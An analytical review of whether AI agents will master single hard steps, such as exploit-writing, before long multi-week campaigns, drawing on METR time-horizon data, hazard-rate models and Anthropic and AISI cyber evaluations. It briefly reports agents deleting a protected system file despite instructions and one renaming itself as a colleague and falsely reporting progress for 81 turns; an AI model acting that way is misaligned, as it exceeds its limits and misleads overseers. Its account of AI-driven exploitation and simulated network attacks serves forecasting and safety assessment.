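The link held in at least one test on a new model. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* (2026) used Anthropic's own version of the index to predict an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before METR published a figure. METR's chart later put it at about 4 hours, according to Naam, so the prediction was too high by about half a doubling. The same method predicted a 50% horizon of 40.3 hours, which METR could not check because its longest task was 30 hours.

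Some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian allowed for a curve, and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute ones. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes the line was close to straight, so the five-point rule may still work in the range that matters here, but METR has few very long tasks to test it on.

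Naam thinks the rule badly overestimates what AI can do at work. From company data, he estimates the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible tasks. The index implies horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Experts do the work faster than the people METR timed, which explains part of the gap, but Naam cites an estimate that this accounts for at most a factor of ten.

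His figures cast doubt on using the index to predict long-horizon agency in the real world. They are less useful for predicting which of the two abilities will come first, because an agent that fails at a 16-minute job has hardly failed because the job is long. Messy conditions seem to make short tasks harder too, which would delay decisive steps as well as long campaigns.

### What a correlation says about the order

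Even a perfect correlation would not settle which ability comes first. Suppose the index determines a model's 80% horizon exactly, and horizons double every 4.3 months. A decisive step that takes a skilled person 4 hours would come within reach 5.4 doublings, or about 23 months, before a 167-hour project. If the step took 40 hours, the lead would be about 9 months. In this example, the lead exists only because one task is longer than the other, not because capabilities are jagged. The actual lead could be longer, because pursuing a goal for a month takes more than completing a month-long test.

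A strong correlation makes some futures unlikely. For example, it would be surprising if models reliably solved 40-hour problems for five years but made no progress on 160-hour ones, because one ability would have to depart from the general trend for that long.

But the trend describes averages over many tests, and a decisive step is a single task. Among tests with more than 25 scores, Ho and colleagues' method explained 71% of the variation on average, so a model could still be unusually good at one of them. Epoch AI also notes that a highly specialised model may get a low index score even if it is very capable in its own field. A model trained mainly for one branch of science could therefore supply a missing step in that field while ranking far below the leading agents.

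### Persistence inside a hard step

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Nate Soares (2023) gives a reason why the two abilities would be connected, based on what long tasks require. The world is large and full of surprises, so anyone carrying out a big project keeps running into obstacles they didn't plan for. To succeed, an AI system has to find a way around each obstacle and then return to the same target.

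Soares calls this behaviour "wanting", a word he uses to describe what the system does, not what it feels. He writes that nobody would say a blender wants to blend apples, but that talk of goals would start to make sense if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. He concludes that being good at long, difficult tasks and acting as though one has goals are more or less the same fact. He adds, admitting that he offers even less argument for this, that the goals an AI system acquires need not be the ones its developers intended.

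The argument also applies to some decisive steps. Suppose each discovery in the expert's three-week search for an exploit changes what to look for next. An agent that does the same work in an afternoon still has to deal with most of the same crashes, promising flaws that turn out to be harmless, and software that behaves differently from its documentation. If it lost track of its goal after each surprise, it would never finish. An agent that can complete such a step therefore already has some of the ability to recover and replan that a month-long campaign needs.

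This reasoning does not apply to a step that a model solves by recall, because the model meets no obstacles on the way to the answer. The laboratory correction may be such a step. Getting the procedure to work at the bench might take weeks of setbacks, but the people in the laboratory could deal with those.

A step solved by brute sampling is a less obvious exception. A short program can request a thousand independent attempts from a model and stop when one passes a check. The program and the model together keep returning to their target after failure, so Soares's definition might count them as wanting something. But they respond to every failure by just trying again, so they could not adapt if the administrator installed an update that made the whole approach useless.

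Soares mentions chess as a partial exception to his claim about current AI. A chess program steers toward checkmate whatever its opponent plays, and he accepts this as a limited form of wanting. But the program does nothing if someone turns the board over, because it can act only within the rules of the game. An agent that has practised finding exploits on test machines might be persistent in an equally narrow way. It could recover from a hundred crashes and still fail when the company renting it a server cancels the account.

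Better single answers can also make long campaigns possible. Software can repeatedly give a model a record of events so far and prompt it for the best next action toward a fixed goal. If the answers are good enough, the system pursues the goal for weeks, even though the model retains nothing between requests. But choosing the next action in the third week requires identifying which of thousands of earlier events still matter, and a model that is excellent at finding exploits may be unable to do that.

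People may also deliberately keep the two abilities separate. A reviewer of Soares's post noted that developers could, in principle, avoid building AI that pursues long-term goals on its own, for example by keeping humans involved, but expected commercial pressure to make this difficult.

### Splitting long projects into short ones

An agent might not need to work on one thing for months to complete a project that takes months. Cotra, by then at METR, argued this in February 2026 in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She points out that it's almost impossible to divide an hour of debugging among several people, because each action depends on exactly what came before. A simple browser game that takes eight hours to write is easier to divide, but the parts keep affecting one another. A month-long project often benefits from being split up, and people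 nearly always divide projects that take years.

Cotra suggests that most large software projects may be bundles of separate tasks that each take a few weeks. In the extreme version of this view, agents that could consistently complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Some agents would divide up and manage the work, and others would do the pieces. With good records, no single agent would need to understand the whole project.

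The agents would have to succeed consistently, because a six-month project of about 1,000 hours contains roughly twelve 80-hour pieces. With an 80% chance at each piece, they would complete all twelve only 7% of the time if nobody repaired the failures. The manager would have to notice which pieces had gone wrong, including ones that looked finished.

Cotra doubts that the extreme version is right. Even when a team tracks its goals carefully, its members benefit from an intuitive sense of the whole project that no list of tasks fully captures. She writes that it might take two months to divide a six-month project cleanly enough for people without this sense to carry it out. Still, AI agents are cheap and patient enough to do far more planning and record-keeping than human teams, so she thinks the approach might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

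Her example suggests how much planning could limit such agents. If dividing a project always took a third as long as the project itself, agents that could manage 80 hours of planning could divide projects of up to 240 hours, or six working weeks. That limit is well short of unlimited, but it's longer than the month-long attack on the water utilities. To take on longer projects, the agents would have to divide the planning too, and planning may be the part that most needs a single agent to see the whole project.

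An attack is also harder to divide than a software project. A finished piece of software usually stays finished, but an attacker may lose access to a computer that the next day's work depended on. Whoever manages the attack would need to keep revising the plan, and each revision would take up some of the time that dividing the work was supposed to save.

Decomposition could even reverse the expected order. Cotra says that a mathematician who spends a year on a hard conjecture before making a breakthrough may be doing a real year-long task. If the missing exploit takes an expert three weeks of connected thought and the rest of the attack consists of two-day jobs, agents could learn to run the campaign before they could find the exploit. If the exploit takes an afternoon, they should learn to find it first. The order depends on the longest part of each task that can't be broken up, so comparing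 total hours can be misleading.

A colleague of Cotra's at METR proposed measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large team of people would need to complete it. For tasks of up to about 20 hours, this has been close to the time one person would need, but for much longer projects the two could diverge quickly. If team time is the better measure of difficulty, horizons measured in one person's hours could jump from weeks to years after a modest improvement in the agents.

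### Does training on short tasks carry over?

Developers can train both depth and persistence with reinforcement learning on tasks that require tools. An agent that practises repairing software has to run programs, read error messages and change its approach. These skills help with both finding an exploit and keeping a long project going. It is still uncertain how well practice on short tasks prepares a model for much longer ones.

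Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) tested this in *h1* with a small language model and school mathematics problems. They chained the problems so that the answer to one became a number in the next. Training only on single problems raised the model's accuracy on them from 83% to 87%, but its accuracy on chains of two rose only from 35% to 37%, and on chains of five from 3.6% to 3.9%. The model got better at individual problems but hardly any better at carrying results from one to the next.

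The researchers then trained the model on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. Accuracy rose to 59% on chains of two and 9.8% on chains of five. It also rose on chains of six to eight, which the model had never seen in training, but stayed below 4%. On a competition mathematics exam, accuracy rose from 5% to 10.5%. Training only on the longest chains failed because the model succeeded too rarely, which is the problem Barak and Edelman expected with delayed rewards.

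The experiment suggests that developers may be able to get around this problem by building long training tasks out of short ones they already have. In a simplified mathematical model, Motwani and colleagues show that the number of attempts needed to train directly on long chains grows exponentially with their length, while lengthening the chains gradually avoids this. But the experiment used problems that take a person a few minutes, and linking them automatically is much easier than creating realistic tasks that take a month.

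In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to imitate correct actions in four-step jobs that used software tools to sort, filter and edit tables. At each step, the model chose between two actions. It completed all 20 test jobs with four steps, but only 5 of 20 with eight steps and none of 20 with sixteen. Each step produced another table, so in longer jobs the model saw more material irrelevant to its next action.

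When the researchers hid the contents of every table except those needed for the next correct action, the same model completed all 20 eight-step jobs and 18 of the 20 sixteen-step jobs. It had learned how to do the steps but could not reliably tell which one to do next. The result overstates the model's ability, because the researchers used the correct answer to decide what to hide, and an agent working alone would have to decide that for itself. Larger models may need less help. One with 27 billion parameters, about sixteen times as many as the small one, completed 16 of the 20 longest jobs with every table visible and no special training. It was also newer, so its size may not be the reason.

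Developers are already training agents specifically for long tasks. *KLong* (2026) describes one for tasks that exceed a model's usual limits on text and time. The agent first learned to imitate records of very long tasks, cut into pieces, and then trained through reinforcement learning with gradually longer time limits. It did much better than strong alternatives on very long tasks and also improved on other coding tasks. The need for special training suggests that persistence does not follow automatically from skill at short tasks, although the improvement on other coding tasks suggests that the two overlap.

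Some of the missing ability may come from the software around the model. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, finds that agents increasingly depend on this software to coordinate long tasks and recover from errors, though researchers have trouble separating its contribution from the model's. Developers can improve the software without training a new model, so an agent's persistence could increase suddenly between model releases while its skill at hard steps stayed the same. The survey also concludes that no theory yet predicts how performance declines as tasks get longer.

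## Do agents fail because a task is long or because it contains a hard step?

Suppose the campaign against the water utilities takes 500 actions. One is finding the exploit, and the other 499 are routine, such as renting a server or reading a log file. If an AI agent attempts the campaign and fails, it may have made a mistake in one of the routine actions, even though it nearly always gets each of them right. Or it may have been unable to find the exploit.

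These explanations lead to different forecasts. If small mistakes accumulate over a long task, an agent could become excellent at finding exploits and still be unable to finish a campaign that takes hundreds of ordinary actions. Persistence would then be a separate ability, and it could lag for years. If long tasks mostly fail at their hardest step, an agent that learns to do hard steps will soon finish long tasks too.

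### How small errors compound

If a single wrong step ruins the task, an agent with step accuracy p completes H steps with probability p^H, as in the earlier example of a 100-step project. To find the longest task it can complete at a required success rate s, set p^H equal to s and take logarithms of both sides. That gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), or

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

With a required success rate of 50%, ln(s) is −0.693. An agent with 99% step accuracy has ln(p) = −0.01005, so it can manage about 69 steps. One with 99.9% accuracy can manage about 693, ten times as many, although the two agents' scores on a test of single steps would differ by less than one percentage point. When errors are rare, the task length H is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length.

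Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that slowing progress on short tests can hide rapid progress on long tasks. The task length it predicts is just as sensitive to the required success rate. If the agent with 99.9% accuracy per step must complete the whole task 99% of the time, it can manage only 10 steps.

The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, that errors are independent, and that the agent never recovers from one. It underestimates how long a task agents can do if they repair their mistakes, and overestimates it if one mistake makes the next more likely. If some steps are much harder than others, a single step can matter more than all the rest.

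Two agents can complete the 500-action campaign at almost the same rate but fail for different reasons. Suppose one always finds the exploit but gets only 99% of routine actions right, so it completes the campaign 0.66% of the time (0.99⁴⁹⁹). The other gets 99.9% of routine actions right but finds the exploit only 1% of the time, so it completes the campaign 0.61% of the time (0.999⁴⁹⁹ × 0.01). Only the first agent can reliably give the criminal group its missing step. To tell such agents apart, researchers have to change the length of a task without changing its difficulty, or look at where in a task the failures happen.

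### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues built a long task with no hard steps. They gave a language model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model didn't need to plan or use outside knowledge.

All but the two smallest models got the first step right nearly every time. But within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had a correct total in fewer than half of its runs. By the compounding formula, a 15-step horizon corresponds to a step accuracy of about 95.5%, well below the model's first-step accuracy, so its accuracy must have fallen during the run.

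To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns given to the model so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. Even with no errors in the record, accuracy was lower than on turn 1, so the length of the text did some harm by itself. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a text full of errors may be another error. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled a long, correct record almost perfectly, but errors in the record still reduced their accuracy.

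Models trained to think before answering didn't have this problem. When the researchers ran the Qwen3 models with thinking switched on, accuracy on turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer in the record was wrong. They suggest that reinforcement learning teaches a model to aim for success more than for likely text. Another possible reason is that the software deletes the model's earlier thinking, so the model starts each turn fresh. Models without thinking also improved when the researchers removed the earlier turns, which supports this second explanation.

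In a second experiment, the models received many words at once and had to add them up. Without written reasoning, none of the large models could handle more than six words. With it, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the compounding formula held exactly, these results would correspond to step accuracies of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81%. The results are from 2025, and newer models have replaced all three.

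The researchers acknowledge that a model could add the numbers in groups, so 2,176 additions need not be 2,176 dependent steps. Still, the running-total task shows that length alone can make a model fail even when it finds every step easy. In real work, though, agents can often check for mistakes and undo them, which the scoring didn't allow for. The result also suggests that a weakness in persistence may not last long, because a training change that developers made largely to help with harder problems also removed self-conditioning.

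### Making a task longer on purpose

Two studies from 2026 lengthened tasks for tool-using agents in a controlled way. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) analysed 10,664 runs by nine models on four kinds of task. In the most agent-like kind, the agent had to follow a hidden chain of nodes, inspecting each to find the next, and every hop required the same kind of action.

Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o-mini both completed every chain of two or four hops. Qwen2.5-72B completed 87% of eight-hop chains and 13% of sixteen-hop chains, while GPT-4o-mini completed 20% and 7%. Because the chains were designed with equally hard hops, length must have caused most of these failures. Failures also rose faster with length than the compounding formula predicts. An agent that completes 87% of eight-hop chains should complete about 76% of sixteen-hop chains, since each amounts to two eight-hop chains in a row.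 The percentages appear to be based on only 15 runs each, so they are rough estimates.

Across all tasks, Mittal compared three shapes for the decline in success. Steady compounding fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, success held up until some length and then dropped. But within long runs, average step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. A single early error carried forward may explain part of that fall, because agents rarely recovered after a mistake.

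Mittal also tested whether the number of steps or the amount of text caused the failures. Putting all the operations into one prompt lowered success, but success then fell at about the same rate as before as tasks got longer. Shortening the record of earlier turns made the decline steeper. Nie and colleagues' agent did better when they hid irrelevant tables, but Mittal's shortened record left out some of the agent's own earlier work. Cutting text probably helps only if someone knows which parts the agent will need.

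The paper projects success rates of 42% on eight-step tasks and 24% on hundred-step ones from an average step accuracy of 0.61, but its own formula gives 2% and practically zero. The models are also small or old by late 2026 standards, so the study is better evidence about how success declines as tasks get longer than about how long a task current agents can complete.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, collected more than 3,100 agent runs on HORIZON, a set of tests covering websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They measured a task's length by the fewest actions an ideal agent would need, so a simple task doesn't count as long just because an agent spends 50 actions failing at it. Buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight actions on this measure. They lengthened tasks by adding necessary steps, such as extra permission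 checks, or by joining several tasks into one.

As tasks were lengthened, success held up or declined gently at first and then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few additions on websites and much later in operating systems and databases. This looks more like a limit on how much an agent can keep in order at once, which depends on the setting, than like steady compounding or one hard step. Steady compounding would take the most percentage points off the success rate at the start. The pattern also doesn't suggest one hard step, at least where the researchers joined tasks that agents could often do separately.

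The researchers checked a language model against a human expert on 40 runs, then used it to sort the failures by cause. Failures of planning and memory became more common as tasks got longer. One agent was told to leave sensitive system files alone but later wrote and ran a script that deleted one, even though the instruction was still in the text it could see. Mistakes like this almost never happen in short tasks. The main comparison used GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, so the exact task lengths at which success collapsed are out of date.

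### Where the fatal mistake happens

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs by six systems of cooperating agents, looking for the earliest mistake that led to each failure. In the median run, that mistake came 18% of the way through.

If the hazard rate were constant, the median would be that early only if more than 97% of all runs failed. With a lower failure rate, fatal mistakes would be spread more evenly along the run. The collections contain only failed runs, so we can't check how often runs failed. An early median might mean that the hardest part of a task is deciding how to approach it. It might also be an artefact, because agents often keep working long after a fatal mistake, which makes the mistake look earlier as a share of the run.

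In one run, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the address of some software. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Each action was easy, but the agent never stopped to check whether its plan was working.

This seems to be common. In 72% of the failed runs, the system produced or received information that contradicted its mistaken belief before the run ended, and in 88% of those it did not act on that information. In 31% of runs, an agent or tool flagged a problem, but no response removed the error. These figures come from a language model that read each run once, and the systems are older. In 37 of the 88 runs that human readers also labeled, the model placed the mistake earlier than the human label.

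If the pattern holds for newer agents, the main obstacle to long tasks is that agents recover poorly from their errors. This favours neither task length nor a hard step as the explanation. An agent that makes one ordinary error and bases the rest of its work on it can fail without meeting a hard step or making many errors.

### A half-life for AI agents

Most of the debate about length and difficulty has used METR's data. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, the same chance of fatal failure in each minute that a person would need for the task. Success then declines like radioactivity. If h is the 50% time horizon and t the length of the task,

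chance of success = 0.5^(t/h).

This is the compounding formula with human minutes in place of steps. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents in early 2025 were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

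People did better on long tasks than they would have at a constant hazard. They completed about half of the tasks that lasted an hour and a half. At a constant hazard, they would have completed only 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, which are eight times as long (Ord's text gives 6.25%, apparently a slip), but they completed more than 20%. People may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, or the result may come from averaging skilled people with less skilled ones.

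A forum post, *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, offers a rival explanation based on hard steps. A longer task has more subtasks and is therefore more likely to contain a very difficult one. Suppose each task draws a number of random difficulties in proportion to its length, and each AI draws random strengths in proportion to its ability. The AI succeeds if its highest number beats the task's highest number. Since the highest of all the numbers is equally likely to be any of them, the AI's chance of success is its share of the draws:

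chance of success = h / (h + t).

This is METR's logistic curve with the slope β equal to 1. The post compares that prediction with METR's fits for 14 AI models, whose slopes range from 0.71 to 1.13. Noise in the human times would flatten the curves, which could explain why most of the slopes are a little below 1.

Its author accepts that neither explanation is complete, because agents recover from small errors and also fail at subtasks other than the hardest. Ord replied that a more natural model would require an agent to pass every subtask in a series of varying difficulty. He regarded the constant-hazard model as a baseline and had always expected a better one to replace it.

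Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull:

chance of success = exp(−(t/a)^k).

Here *a* sets the length scale and *k* sets how the hazard changes during the task. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1, rises if *k* is above 1 and falls if *k* is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model, clustering around 0.6, and the estimate for people was 0.37. Newer models had lower hazards throughout the task, but *k* had hardly changed over the years.

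Ord concluded that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. If so, agents would do better on very long tasks than a constant hazard suggests, and worse on very short ones. The curves nearly agree around the 50% horizon and differ greatly far from it:

| Length of task | Constant hazard | Hardest subtask | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 91% | 84% |
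| Equal to the 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the 50% horizon | 25% | 33% | 35% |
| Ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 9% | 6% |

An agent with a 16-hour horizon would complete a 160-hour project once in a thousand tries according to one column and once in eleven according to another. The difference matters a great deal to an attacker who can keep trying, if the tries are independent. But as Ord reports, the Weibull and METR's logistic curve fit the data about equally well, even though their 99% horizons differ by a factor of twenty.

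### How a mixture of tasks imitates a falling hazard

The evidence for a falling hazard has a more basic problem, which Ord had raised in a 2025 footnote. METR compares results on short tasks with results on different, longer tasks, rather than tracking an agent's progress through a single task. Some tasks are also harder than others per minute of human time.

Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard. An agent has a constant 10% chance of failing in each hour of work on easy tasks, and a constant 90% chance on hard ones. It completes 90% of easy one-hour tasks and 10% of hard ones, or 50% overall. It completes 81% of easy two-hour tasks and 1% of hard ones, or 41% overall. The overall figure falls to 36.5% for three-hour tasks and 32.8% for four-hour tasks.

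The agent's hazard is constant within every task, but across all tasks its chance of failing falls from 50% in the first hour to 18% in the second, 11% in the third and 10% in the fourth. This happens because nearly all the hard tasks have failed by the second hour, so the later figures mostly reflect the easy ones.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, November 2026) proved that this problem affects every time-horizon curve that could suggest a falling hazard. If the slope β of METR's logistic curve is 1 or less, some mixture of tasks with constant hazards produces exactly the same curve, and so does some mixture of tasks with rising hazards. The same is true of Weibull curves with k of 1 or less. More data can't help, because even a perfectly measured curve would fit falling, constant and rising hazards. The condition on β means that the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50%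 horizon. Kwa and colleagues found ratios between a quarter and a sixth, which meet it.

The proof also applies to the hardest-subtask model. That model's curve, h / (h + t), exactly matches the curve produced when each task has a constant hazard and the hazards are exponentially distributed across tasks. METR's curve therefore cannot show whether failure depends entirely on the hardest step or builds up steadily with length, because both explanations predict the same success rate at every length.

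### What repeated runs reveal

Running an agent twice on each task provides some of the missing information. In the example with easy and hard tasks, both runs of a one-hour task succeed 81% of the time if the task is easy and 1% if it is hard, or 41% overall. Single runs of two-hour tasks also succeed 41% of the time because, with a constant hazard, two separate hours of work carry the same risk as two hours in a row.

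If the hazard falls over time, two one-hour runs would be riskier than one two-hour run, because they would go through the dangerous first hour twice. If the hazard rises, the two shorter runs would be safer. Zhao therefore finds the length at which a single run is as likely to succeed as two runs of a one-hour task. A length of more than two hours points to a falling hazard, and a length of less than two hours points to a rising one.

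Zhao applied this method to both releases of METR's records of individual runs, an older one and a newer, larger one. No model showed statistically clear evidence of a falling hazard under any of the main versions of the analysis. This doesn't rule out falling hazards, because the data might be too noisy to detect them.

For the five strongest models in the older release, including o3 and GPT-5, the results suggested a rising hazard. This held even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches, so that a fault shared by runs launched together could not make them agree. In the newer release, the basic analysis suggested a rising hazard for nine of the ten strongest models. But when Zhao dropped tasks whose length METR had estimated rather than measured by timing people, the results suggested it for none of the ten. Nobody has established why the source of the times matters so much.

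All of this depends on assumptions that METR's data can't verify, including that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length and that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one. If that is wrong, the apparent rise could come entirely from difficulty increasing faster than human completion time from one task to the next, rather than from agents getting worse as they work.

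Suppose, as an extreme case, that an agent always solves some tasks and never solves others. Two runs then succeed exactly as often as one, and Zhao's method gives the steepest possible rise in hazard. But the agent may be failing because some tasks contain a step it can't do, rather than because it becomes more likely to fail as it works.

METR's agents are fairly close to that extreme. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures if every run were independent and the usual logistic curve were correct. The actual figure was 83%. Random slips scattered along a task would produce more mixed results, so this favours the view that particular tasks contain particular obstacles. It isn't conclusive, because an agent could make the same careless slip every time.

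Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for agents barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, which is further evidence against a constant hazard. With a constant hazard, an agent with a half-life of 15 minutes would complete 91% of 2-minute tasks but only 25% of 30-minute ones. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily, which could be because longer tasks have more steps or because they are more likely to contain a hard one. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship might change again for tasks longer than METR's longest.

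Zhao suggests an experiment that could answer more of this question. Researchers would cut off one task at several lengths, run each version many times, and insert errors to see whether agents recover. Differences between tasks would not affect the comparison, because every version would come from the same task.

Even if hard steps explain most failures in METR's tasks, it doesn't follow that agents that can find exploits will soon be able to run attack campaigns. The hard step in a four-hour programming job may be a difficult algorithm, but in a month-long attack it may be sorting through weeks of old notes, and getting better at finding exploits might not help with that.

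## What does the record in computer security show?

The two abilities are easiest to compare in computer security, because testers have measured both in the same AI models. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find unknown flaws in software and write exploits for them. That month the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that the same model could carry out a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish.

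### From finding flaws to exploiting them

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was good at finding software flaws but rarely wrote a working exploit without help. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the later Mythos Preview on flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in part of the Firefox web browser. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. When the team repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 and got partway in 29 other attempts. The test used a copy of the browser component without some of the protections that normally surround it, so a working exploit would have been only part of an attack on someone's computer.

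The team also ran each model once on about 7,000 starting points in roughly a thousand open-source programs. They graded the worst failure from each run on a scale from 1 (an ordinary crash) to 5 (complete control over what the program does next). Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten programs, all with the latest fixes installed. That is about one run in 700, a rate that would be much more useful to an attacker who could use any program on the list than to one who needed a particular program.

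The team found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, the oldest of them 27 years old. They believe thousands of the flaws are serious. Security contractors checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. But Anthropic hired those contractors, and more than 99% of the flaws still had no fix in April, so the company withheld their details and outsiders could check few of its claims.

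Mythos Preview scanned the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, several thousand times without producing an exploit that worked from another computer. It did write several that gave full control to someone who already had an ordinary account on the machine. Of the two kinds, only an exploit that works from another computer would let a group outside the network get in.

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not train the model specifically for this work, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, that is evidence against a long gap, because the improvements that made the model better at a decisive step also help agents with other work.

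### Single steps that took hours

Writing the exploit is one step for a criminal group, but Mythos Preview did it in an agent run, reading code, testing its guesses on the running program and starting again when they were wrong. It took several hours to produce an exploit for a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. An exploit for a publicly known Linux flaw took half a day and cost less than $1,000, and a second took slightly under a day and cost less than $2,000. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for exploits in the evening and had a working one by morning.

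In the FreeBSD and Linux cases, people set up the software and wrote the first request, then did nothing more until the exploit was finished. For some browser exploits, researchers partly directed the work by helping the model turn its first result into a more powerful exploit. Another company had already shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the FreeBSD flaw with a person's guidance, so someone willing to guide a model could probably have obtained some exploits shortly before Mythos Preview existed.

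Professional penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems, told Anthropic that some of the exploits would have taken them weeks. Nobody timed them, but if they were right, AI was completing some tasks that take people weeks by April 2026. At least part of that work had to be done in sequence. In one of the Linux cases, a defence blocked the obvious way forward, and the model had to find another before it could continue. Soares's argument predicts this kind of persistence within a hard step.

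Much of the searching was done in parallel, however. The team ran the model about a thousand times to search the operating system OpenBSD, for less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Under METR's rule, these short searches do not count as one long task.

### A 32-step attack

AISI tests whether models can connect many such tasks by having them attack simulated networks called cyber ranges. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones, where the attack takes 32 steps, from first looking around a company's network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates the attack would take a person 20 hours.

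Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version had never completed it.

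With only ten attempts each, the rise from three successes to six could easily be chance. If the two versions were equally good, they would still differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The success at Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely, though. AISI noted that the gain came from a later version of the same model, so an agent's ability to sustain an attack can increase without a new product release.

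The averages also hint at why attempts failed. In April, Mythos Preview completed about 220 steps over ten attempts. The three successful attempts account for 96 of those, which leaves about 18 steps for each of the seven failures. If every step had carried the same risk of failure, a 30% completion rate would imply a step accuracy of 96.3%, and the failed attempts would have ended after about 12 steps on average. They lasted longer than that, which is consistent with the harder steps coming later in the attack. This evidence is weak, partly because AISI limited computation and the model was still making progress when it reached the limit.

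AISI also tested single skills with puzzles in which a model breaks into a small system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert puzzles, and no model could solve any of them before April 2025. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* points out that Mythos Preview was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on easier puzzles, and that its advantage was larger in The Last Ones. So in the same month, Anthropic found a large improvement in the model's ability to write exploits, and AISI found one in its ability to carry out long attacks.

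The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because Anthropic's most impressive exploits are the best of thousands of runs, whereas AISI counted how many of ten attempts succeeded. This difference makes AI's ability to carry out a single step look further ahead of its ability to carry out a long attack than it was. A model that sometimes did weeks of expert work on an exploit usually failed at a 20-hour attack, but an attacker could repeat that attack too. If each attempt independently had a 30% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 83% of the time.

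### How fast cyber horizons are growing

AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks that AI models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. At that rate, task length grows 5.9-fold in a year, rather than 2.8-fold at the earlier rate. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

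A separate study by Lyptus Research, done with the help of ten security professionals, found a similar acceleration. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports doubling times of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours. The studies used different tasks, success rates and limits on computation, so the difference between 4.7 and 5.7 months probably doesn't mean much.

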